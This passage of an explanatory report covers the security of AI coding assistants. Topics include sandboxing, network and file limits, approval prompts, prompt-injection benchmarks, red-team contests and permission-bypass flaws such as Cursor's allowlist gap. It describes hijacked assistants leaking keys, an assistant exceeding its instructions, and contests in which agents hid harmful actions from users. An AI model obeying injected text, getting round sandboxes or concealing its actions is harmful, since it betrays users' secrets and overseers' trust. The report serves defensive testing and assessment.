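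Anthropic tested this classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. The 52 cases are a small sample, and they came from an assistant exceeding its instructions, not from attackers. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through, so a classifier probably protects better against an assistant's mistakes than against a determined attacker.

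File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits a hijacked assistant could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Egress limits assume that approved destinations are safe. That assumption failed in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. A malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to everything a program can do there, and changed the proxy to accept only the session's own credential.

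Virtual machines provide stronger separation than command sandboxes because each has its own kernel. Protection depends as much on what runs inside the boundary as on how strong the boundary is. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) still run directly on the developer's machine. The whole assistant can instead run inside a container or virtual machine. However, this isolation can also block a company's security software, which could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

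Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker gains by stealing one, and a proxy can keep the real credential away from the assistant. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a restricted credential that works with a proxy. The proxy checks that the assistant is pushing code to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. A similar proxy could add the secret key to the tests' requests in the bug-fixing example. Instructions in the issue could then no longer make the assistant reveal the key, but they might still make it misuse the cloud service through the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised, a problem that NIST's work on agent identity also addresses.

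### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's guidance turns these layers into three mandatory controls and six recommended ones, based on the Red Team's experience. The mandatory controls are:

1. **Block network access except to known-good destinations.** Otherwise an attacker could open a remote connection to the machine or send out login keys and source code. New connections need manual approval unless a narrow allowlist covers them. NVIDIA also recommends limiting domain-name lookups to trusted servers, since the lookups themselves can carry data out.
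2. **Block file writes outside the workspace.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as `~/.zshrc`, which the shell reads when it starts. A command planted there would later run outside the sandbox. Company policy should block writes to known sensitive paths even if the user approves them, but may let users approve others.
3. **Block writes to the assistant's configuration files, wherever they are.** Hooks and MCP settings can contain commands that often run outside the sandbox, and instruction files influence later sessions. Only the user should change these files, by editing them directly. An approval prompt is not enough.

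The third control would stop an assistant from copying a stranger's text into AGENTS.md, though it would be somewhat less convenient for developers who like the assistant to maintain that file. It would not stop a hostile configuration file that arrives with a repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that made Claude Code process a project's files before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a hook in the repository would run as soon as the developer opened the project.

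The recommended controls reduce the remaining risk:

| Recommended control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Prevent reads outside the workspace | An attacker finds it harder to explore the machine and locate secrets |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible | Hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts would otherwise run outside the limits |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | An exploit against the sandbox's kernel does not directly compromise the developer's machine |
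| Ask for approval every time an action would break isolation | One approval for a harmless connection could otherwise cover a later malicious one |
| Inject secrets where programs need them, without sharing them with the assistant | The assistant cannot leak a secret it never receives |
| Manage the sandbox's life cycle | Code and secrets would otherwise accumulate for a later attack to find |

NVIDIA suggests applying the controls in tiers. The first is a company denylist that users can't override with allowlists or approvals. The second lets the assistant read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions for known needs, such as reading one named login key. The sandbox blocks everything else unless the user approves each case.

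In the bug-fixing example, the mandatory controls would stop the assistant from sending the key to an unknown server, but not from leaking it through a public pull request if the code-hosting site is on the allowlist. Keeping the key away from the assistant would prevent that leak, so secret injection should probably be mandatory for any assistant that reads public issues. The guidance also leaves out manipulated output, such as a repair with a deliberate flaw. NVIDIA treats that risk as the user's responsibility.

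### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. When an assistant has all three, a stranger can tell it to find a secret and send it out. The bug-fixing assistant has all three, since it can read the key, reads the stranger's issue and has network access. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft.

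Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes changes such as editing or deleting files.

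Meta gives the example of an internal coding assistant that works on production systems but reads only data filtered by author. That restriction would not suit the bug-fixing task, which starts with a stranger's report. Without the ability to change anything, the assistant could diagnose the bug but not repair it. The most practical option is to remove the key and run the tests that need it in a separate system after someone has reviewed the repair. The assistant would then have only two of the three properties, so under the rule it could work unattended.

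But, as with the simple secrecy labels, a hostile issue could still do damage that involves no secret, such as getting the assistant to weaken a security check in the repair or delete the developer's uncommitted work. Willison's trifecta concerns only data theft, so it does not cover this damage. Whether Meta's rule covers it depends on what counts as a sensitive system. A repository whose code thousands of people run arguably qualifies, in which case the assistant has all three properties even without the key. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about this, which makes the rule hard to use as a pass-or-fail test.

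The rule also counts properties only within a single session, so it does not cover attacks that span two sessions. For example, an assistant without secrets can save a stranger's instructions in AGENTS.md, and a later session with the key can then read them. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, and warns that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule works best as a quick check early in the design, before anyone has written detailed rules.

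### What two leading products do by default

Claude Code and Codex apply these layers differently. The table compares their defaults for work on a developer's own machine, according to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation.

| Setting | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A classifier reviews most consequential actions in interactive sessions | An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask |
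| File access | Edits in the working folder proceed automatically, except to protected paths | The sandbox limits access, typically to the current workspace |
| Operating-system sandbox | Optional; a developer or administrator turns it on | On |
| Network | The classifier allows read-only web requests and blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses | Off |

Codex uses a sandbox by default and asks for approval of exceptions, while Claude Code relies on a judgement about each action and makes its sandbox optional. For an assistant that reads public issues, the Codex default is the safer starting point because it does not depend on a model detecting an attack. The difference is smaller in a well-managed company, where administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox. According to OpenAI, Codex also offers an automatic reviewer in place of the user. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires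 the sandbox, allows expected network destinations and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

Turning on a sandbox does not guarantee that every command runs inside it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, explains that if Claude Code cannot start the sandbox, by default it displays a warning and runs commands without one. Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox after the usual permission check.

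By default, Claude Code restricts changes to configuration files less than NVIDIA's third control does. Its protected paths include shell start-up files, MCP settings and most of the `.claude` folder, but the classifier can approve writes to them. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are not protected, so in auto mode the assistant can edit them like any other project file.

Defaults also change quickly. Claude Code normally asked a person before running commands until August 2026, when Anthropic began making the classifier the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written for the research preview, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Claude Code's documentation now describes isolation as an extra layer when the classifier is on.

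### How people respond to approval prompts

In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so neither figure proves that people were careless.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had bypassed permissions or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

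Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

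The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943, a very small benefit for so many interruptions. However, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own machines, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default. An independent repeat with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

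Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks.

Sandboxing makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic found that it cut them by 84% in internal use. The figure does not measure how many attacks sandboxing prevents, and other companies may see a smaller reduction if their projects need many outside services.

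### The case for and against approval prompts

The best argument for asking a person for approval is that the developer has information the harness lacks. A command to delete a database may be routine on a test system and disastrous on a live one with a similar name. A person can also be accountable for the decision. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its developers that they own every line they commit, and calls reviewing each edit the safest default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

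Critics of approval prompts reply that people stop reading them, as the experiment suggests. A prompt may also give too little information for a good decision. For example, "Run the tests?" does not show that a changed test script will read the key. The developer is then responsible for a risk they had no realistic way to see.

Defenders of approval prompts can respond that the problem is asking too often about small things. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when asked about a meaningful piece of work. But they may have rejected plans because they wanted a different approach, so the figure is weak evidence that they would notice an attack. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the assistant more often. They supervise the work as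 a whole, which helps only if they notice a problem before it does damage.

Sometimes the malicious instructions are in the user's own request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. A classifier that checks actions against the user's request has little basis for blocking these actions, because the user's request included them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop such an attack.

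Approval prompts are most useful for rare exceptions to an enforced boundary. A developer who sees three requests a day to contact a new server can reasonably check each one, especially if the prompt shows the destination and the data to be sent.

### What an outside assessor could check

An assessor can check many permission properties without having to trick the model. They can run the commands directly through the assistant's tools and see what the system refuses. Useful properties include:

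- **Limits cover indirect actions.** A permitted test script tries to read a forbidden file and contact an unlisted server, and both attempts fail.
- **Configuration files stay unchanged.** The assessor tries to edit each one, including instruction files, through the file tool, a script and a link from another folder.
- **Nothing in a new project runs before the developer trusts it.** The assessor opens a repository that contains a harmless hook and checks whether the hook runs.
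- **A project cannot loosen its own limits.** Claude Code, for example, ignores a request in a repository's settings to start in auto mode.
- **Failure leaves the limits in place.** With a required sandbox component missing, the product refuses to run commands.
- **Every component has a known place.** The maker lists which tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the boundary, and the assessor confirms the list.
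- **Approvals cover only what the prompt showed.** After approving one connection, the assessor tries a different one and expects a new prompt.
- **Secrets stay away from the model.** A fake key works in the tests but never appears in the model's context or the assistant's files.
- **Approved domains do not lead to other people's accounts.** The assessor tries to upload a file to an approved service with a second account's credential.

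The assessor should record the settings as well as the version for each result.

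## Controlled tests of the security boundary

Boundary tests measure how often a stranger's text can get an assistant to do something harmful within its limits or find a gap in them. The tests place hostile text in the assistant's ordinary work and record whether the assistant acts outside its permitted scope. The permission checks described above establish only what those limits block.

### How a boundary test is built

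A boundary test needs five parts. For the bug-fixing example, they could be:

1. a legitimate task: repair the bug that the issue describes
2. a channel for hostile content: the text of the issue
3. an attacker goal: get a fake key to a server that the testers control
4. a scoring rule: the attack succeeds if the fake key appears in the server's log
5. a measure of useful work: the project's tests pass after the repair, both in runs with the attack and in runs without it

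Without the fifth part, a useless product could get a perfect score. An assistant that never opens issues resists every attack in them. Hu and colleagues tested a design that cut off all communication from the model that read the issue, and it resisted every attack but completed no repairs.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The scoring rule can change this rate a lot. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check did. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a test of web-browsing agents in which attackers diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved their full goal in at most 16%. In the bug-fixing example, the server's log is better evidence than a language model's judgment because it records the theft itself.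 But the log would miss cases where the assistant tried to send the key and the sandbox blocked it, so testers should count those attempts separately.

Testers also have to decide whether they are testing a model or a product. Many tests give a model a prepared transcript and record what it does next, without the sandbox, approval rules or classifier that a product would add. A low rate in such a test may help a company choose a model, but testers need to run the whole product to support a claim that a particular assistant keeps the key safe.

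### AgentDojo and later benchmarks

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and many later tests have followed its design. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with an injection task, which the attacker wants the agent to carry out. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* counts 97 tasks and 629 security test cases across AgentDojo's four simulated environments.

AgentDojo is no longer a good measure of new models. Its standard attacks are fixed texts, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. AgentDojo also has no coding environment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs in the tasks and connects them to another evaluation framework. The institute also gave the agent a Linux command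 line and added more serious attacker goals, including running a program from an untrusted address and stealing all of a user's cloud files.

Later benchmarks are larger. According to *AgentDrift*, Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios and more than 400 tools, and RAS-Eval has 3,802 attack tasks in which the tools actually run. But a larger set of fixed attacks can still be too easy. *AgentDrift* cites research in which a simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed to be stronger, which is more plausible than the idea that a simple filter had solved prompt injection.

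In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded about 49% of the time on one security-oriented task and 37% on another, both well above the overall average. The models were not reliably more careful when the work was about security.

### Attacks designed for the target

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test that used attacks designed for one particular model. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

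The institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute then ran a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments, which the team had not designed them for. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly what a developer will ask the assistant to do.

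The increase from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks, since the model stayed the same. The 11% figure correctly measured how well the model resisted known attacks, but a buyer could easily have read it as a measure of security.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face. Kurakin and colleagues report that attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90% when a language model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text. Much of the earlier evidence for these defences came from tests in which the attacker did not adapt to them.

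Rewording an issue helps an attacker less against an enforced limit such as a firewall. The attacker then has to find an allowed address that can pass on the data, as happened with Claude Cowork.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has used public competitions to collect a wider range of attacks than one team could invent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

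The contest had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. The organisers built these from copies of open-source repositories, code-review pages and transcripts of real coding sessions. Participants placed their text in comments, configuration files or pull-request descriptions. They could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The model then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

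Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contest did not test attacks that build up over a long session, which might do better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that allowed attacks over several turns, but in its main example the attacker is the user, which is a different threat from a stranger's text reaching an honest developer's assistant.

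Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.51% in coding scenarios, 4.82% in general tool use and 3.13% when agents operated a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding transcripts may have resembled material in the models' safety training. If so, the low coding rate may not hold for a harness that presents its input differently.

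The attack success rate depends heavily on what is counted. Only 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but participants often experimented before submitting an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. Against Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of its 37 scored scenarios, or 35%. The 35% figure is the most relevant one for a company deciding whether a determined attacker could get through.

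In most scenarios, the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack can respond to it. But telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the leak of a secret key, so a test for key theft should count every leak as a failure, even if the assistant discloses it.

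After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 of these that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers who develop their attacks on a weak model could therefore badly overestimate the security of a strong one.

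One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that models may share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. A company that uses one model to check another's actions should not assume that the two will fail independently, especially if both read the same hostile text.

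### Tests of coding products

The contest placed models in simulated coding sessions, whereas *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested two products that developers install, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102. In a later summary of that study, Liu and colleagues explain that their test framework loaded a hostile rule file into a project, gave the assistant a normal coding task and recorded the commands it ran. They used five test projects in several programming languages and 314 attacks based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

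Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* reports that data theft succeeded most often and attempts to gain lasting access to the machine least often. Results were similar across projects, and attacks worked with several underlying models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are far above the contest's 2.51% for coding, but the two tests are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues used prepared attacks and placed them in a rule file, which the assistant treats as standing guidance. The contest's denominator includes all participants' failed experiments, and its models were mostly newer. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence about those two products in mid-2025, and the contest is more useful for comparing models.

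*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven tools that connect to MCP servers, including Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Gemini CLI. The researchers put hostile instructions in the descriptions of connected tools and intercepted the resulting tool calls. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, but Cursor was highly susceptible to several kinds of attack, including ones that hid data in a tool's parameters.

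Each product received a risk rating, from low-to-medium for Claude Code to high for Cline. The ratings are based on published reports and the products' designs, not on measured attack success rates. A popular product could therefore receive a worse rating only because more researchers study it. The ratings are useful for deciding what to test, but a buyer cannot use them to estimate how often Cline would leak a key.

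### The "above 85%" figure

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, reports in its abstract that attack success rates exceed 85% against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt. The review includes no replication experiments, and its success rates come mainly from three sources: MCPSecBench, which tests attacks through MCP; IDEsaster, a collection of vulnerabilities in coding products; and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

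The review uses 85% for two different quantities. In the abstract, it is the success rate of adaptive attacks against defences, but in the conclusion and the discussion of MCPSecBench, it is the share of attacks that compromise at least one major platform. If testers tried 20 types of attack on two platforms, and 17 worked on the first but none worked on the second, the share that compromised at least one platform would still be 85%.

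The figure does not fit the review's own table of adaptive attacks very well either. The table lists attack success rates from 78% to 93% against six detection systems, and only three are above 85%. Elsewhere the review gives a rate above 90% for all twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but four of the six table entries contradict this.

None of the six systems is a coding assistant, so a buyer cannot use the figure to estimate how often an attack would succeed against, say, the current version of Codex with its sandbox on. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that published attacks may be a biased sample and that findings may be out of date by publication. The developers of these six detectors had reported attack success rates below 12%, so the table still supports giving little weight to a detector's published rate until someone has tried adapting attacks to that detector.

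### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can open one issue on a public project can usually open many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts. A 1% success rate therefore offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying without penalty.

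A similar calculation shows how little a perfect score can prove. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A test with no successful attacks in 300 trials shows only that the attack success rate is probably below about 1%. A product could pass all 300 trials and still give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to lower the limit to 0.1%.

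Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks released with it. The table below compares several results with the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate. The first row is from the US institute's 2025 test, and the others are Anthropic's results, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6) and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

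| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
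| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

All the predictions are too high because the formula assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack always works in 5 of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 95. The success rate stays at 5% even after a hundred attempts, when the formula predicts 99%. The assistant's maker would also want to know which scenarios are vulnerable, and an average does not show this. In the US institute's test, the average success rate was 57%, but attacks that ran a malicious script succeeded often and attacks that stole a large amount of data succeeded rarely.

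Results also differ between developers. On the benchmark in the last two rows, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 20.8% against OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. An outside company built the benchmark, but Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model came first, so an independent repeat would be useful.

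No attacks succeeded in some of Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, the true attack success rates could still be as high as about 1.5% and 2.3%. Those limits apply only to attackers like those in the tests.

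### Attackers who learn

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls would do no direct harm, because the researchers wanted to test whether the model followed a stranger's instructions separately from whether it recognised danger. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

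Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model. When three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, none succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts per scenario, though a separate run with one of them gave a resistance rate of 99.1%. Each attacker made about 15,000 attempts in total, so by the formula for zero successes, the true success rate should be below 0.02%. But when Gemini 4 Argon itself played the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

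The 0.02% limit was valid only for the weaker attackers. A statistical limit applies only to cases that resemble the sample, and a random sample of past attacks does not resemble the attacks of someone looking for the worst case. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models resist more than 99% of the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's contest. That result is consistent with a 34% failure rate against a stronger attacker.

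An adaptive attacker can also violate the formula's assumption that attempts are independent, because it may learn from each failure. For Argon, attacks succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A constant chance of success per attempt would predict about 26 successes within 320 attempts, but the researchers observed 34. With only 100 scenarios, this difference could be chance, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the same calculation predicts 90, exactly the number observed. The evidence that more capable attackers succeed more often is much stronger than the evidence that attackers improve within a run.

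Participants in Gray Swan's contest sometimes found a template that worked and reused it across scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues saw successful attacks against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rise sharply when this happened. A long run without successful attacks can therefore be followed by many at once.

The Google results don't directly show how often attacks on coding assistants would succeed, because the researchers turned off the protections that Google adds outside its models, and only a few of the scenarios' tools were for software development. In a smaller test with those protections on and AgentDojo's malicious goals, a version of their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. With the protections off and the researchers' own scenarios, the same attacking model had succeeded in 89% of cases within 150 attempts. The two tests differ in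 too many ways to tell how much of the lower success rate was due to the protections.

The results are more worrying for companies that build assistants on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted the strongest attacker in only 1 of 100 scenarios. A company that runs one of these models would have to supply the outside protections itself.

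### Why results expire

The ratings of Claude Code show how quickly a test can go out of date. Maloyan and Namiot rated its vulnerability low partly because it required confirmation before using tools. Huang and colleagues rated its risk low to medium partly because users could see commands before they ran. Anthropic switched to approval by a classifier in August 2026, which may have made the product safer, but both ratings were based partly on a control that many users no longer have.

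Test results also depend on the model and the tools it uses. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If a coding assistant tested only with a shell later gains the ability to operate a browser, its earlier results do not cover attacks through the browser.

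A test result can also become outdated even if the product stays the same, because attackers find better methods. And developers may train on the test material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, states that the model's safety training included prompt-injection scenarios from Gray Swan. Training on realistic attacks is sensible and probably makes the model safer, but a good score on a similar Gray Swan test could then partly reflect familiarity with that style of attack.

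### What a standard test would have to fix

A standard would have to specify the attacker's effort, because "resists prompt injection" has no clear meaning without it. It should state which model generates the attacks, what the attacker knows about the defences, how much feedback the attacker receives and how many days human testers spend. If the standard permanently named one attacking model, the test would become easier to pass every year. A better rule would require an attacker at least as capable as the best model available to the testers on the test date.

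Tests should allow as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. Reports should give success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for each scenario, with the raw counts. They should also show the worst scenarios separately, since an attacker will look for those.

A test of this kind needs many trials to show that attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a company wants no more than a 5% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. The success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and testers would need roughly 5,800 trials without a success to show it, even if the attacker never improved. For a secret as valuable as a production key, it is much easier to keep it out of the assistant's environment and test that it is absent.

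The configuration has to include the model, its reasoning setting, the harness version, the sandbox, the approval mode and every connected tool. The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. Gray Swan's contest turned extended reasoning off for most models, and the replayed attacks worked on Kimi K2 in 35% of cases without it and 30% with it. Testers also need a rule for answering approval prompts. A scripted user who approves everything would be reasonable, since real users approve well over 90% of prompts. Vendors could submit a hardened configuration for a second test, but the default configuration should always be tested because many customers will never change it.

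Some test cases have to stay hidden, or vendors will fix those cases without fixing the weakness behind them. Dziemian and colleagues published the contest's test environment but withheld most of the successful attacks, and they plan further rounds with new scenarios. They also gave AI companies the attacks on their own models. Vendors need those attacks to make repairs, but any case a vendor has seen should move from the hidden set to a set of known attacks.

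Finally, the standard would have to specify when a test result expires. Vendors should retest after introducing a new model or a new type of tool, or after changing the default permissions or how the harness assembles its input. They should also retest when a substantially better method of attack is published. Since vendors update these products often, a full adaptive test for every release would be too expensive. They could run the known attacks on each release to catch old faults that return, and repeat the adaptive test after any of these events or after a fixed period, perhaps six months.

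## Vulnerability reports and incidents in products

Reports on products in use reveal faults that controlled tests miss and show how makers respond to them. Most describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own copy of a product and then tell the maker. Far fewer describe attacks with known victims, and in those there is often little evidence that outside content steered the assistant.

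### Permission checks with gaps

*CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a gap in Cursor's command allowlist before version 2.3. Some commands built into the shell could run without approval even though they were not on the list. An attacker who got the assistant to read hostile text could use these commands to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. A command that the developer had allowed could then run the attacker's code, and the developer would see only the familiar command.

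*Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* describes a flaw that its discoverer, danusminimus, reported in August 2025. Cursor called it a systemic issue in September and released a fix in January 2026. Some versions of the attack worked even with an empty allowlist, so developers could not have protected themselves just by shortening the list. In its guidance, Cursor describes the allowlist as "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible.

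CVE-2025-59532, a 2025 flaw in the command-line version of Codex, let the assistant's own output redefine the sandbox's boundary, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. If the model's output determines where the boundary lies, the sandbox may protect very little even when the operating system enforces that boundary perfectly. An assessor therefore needs to check where the sandbox gets its settings.

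GitHub Copilot had a similar problem with settings files. After a researcher showed that text in an issue could lead Copilot to run harmful code, Microsoft changed its code editor, VS Code, to require confirmation before Copilot edited sensitive files. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat* describes how the same researcher, ahacker1, then used Hacktron, a security tool, to look for a way around the fix. The tool found that the confirmation check did not cover every place an edit could end up. A sound check would examine the edit's final destination at the moment of writing. Exposure also depended on the model, because some GPT models had access to the faulty editing tool and Claude models did not.

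Filters that look for dangerous commands have a more general weakness, since a shell accepts the same command in many spellings. Adversa AI, a security company, tested eleven open-source agents for this weakness, which it named GuardFall. Mynavi News' *AIコーディングエージェントに脆弱性、Bashを悪用し開発環境を侵害* (2026) reports that ten failed. The exception, Continue, works out what a command expands to before checking it. It passed only in its default mode inside an editor. Adversa did not test Cursor, Claude Code or Copilot, whose source code is not public, so the results do not show whether their filters are better.

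### Pinned code that changed

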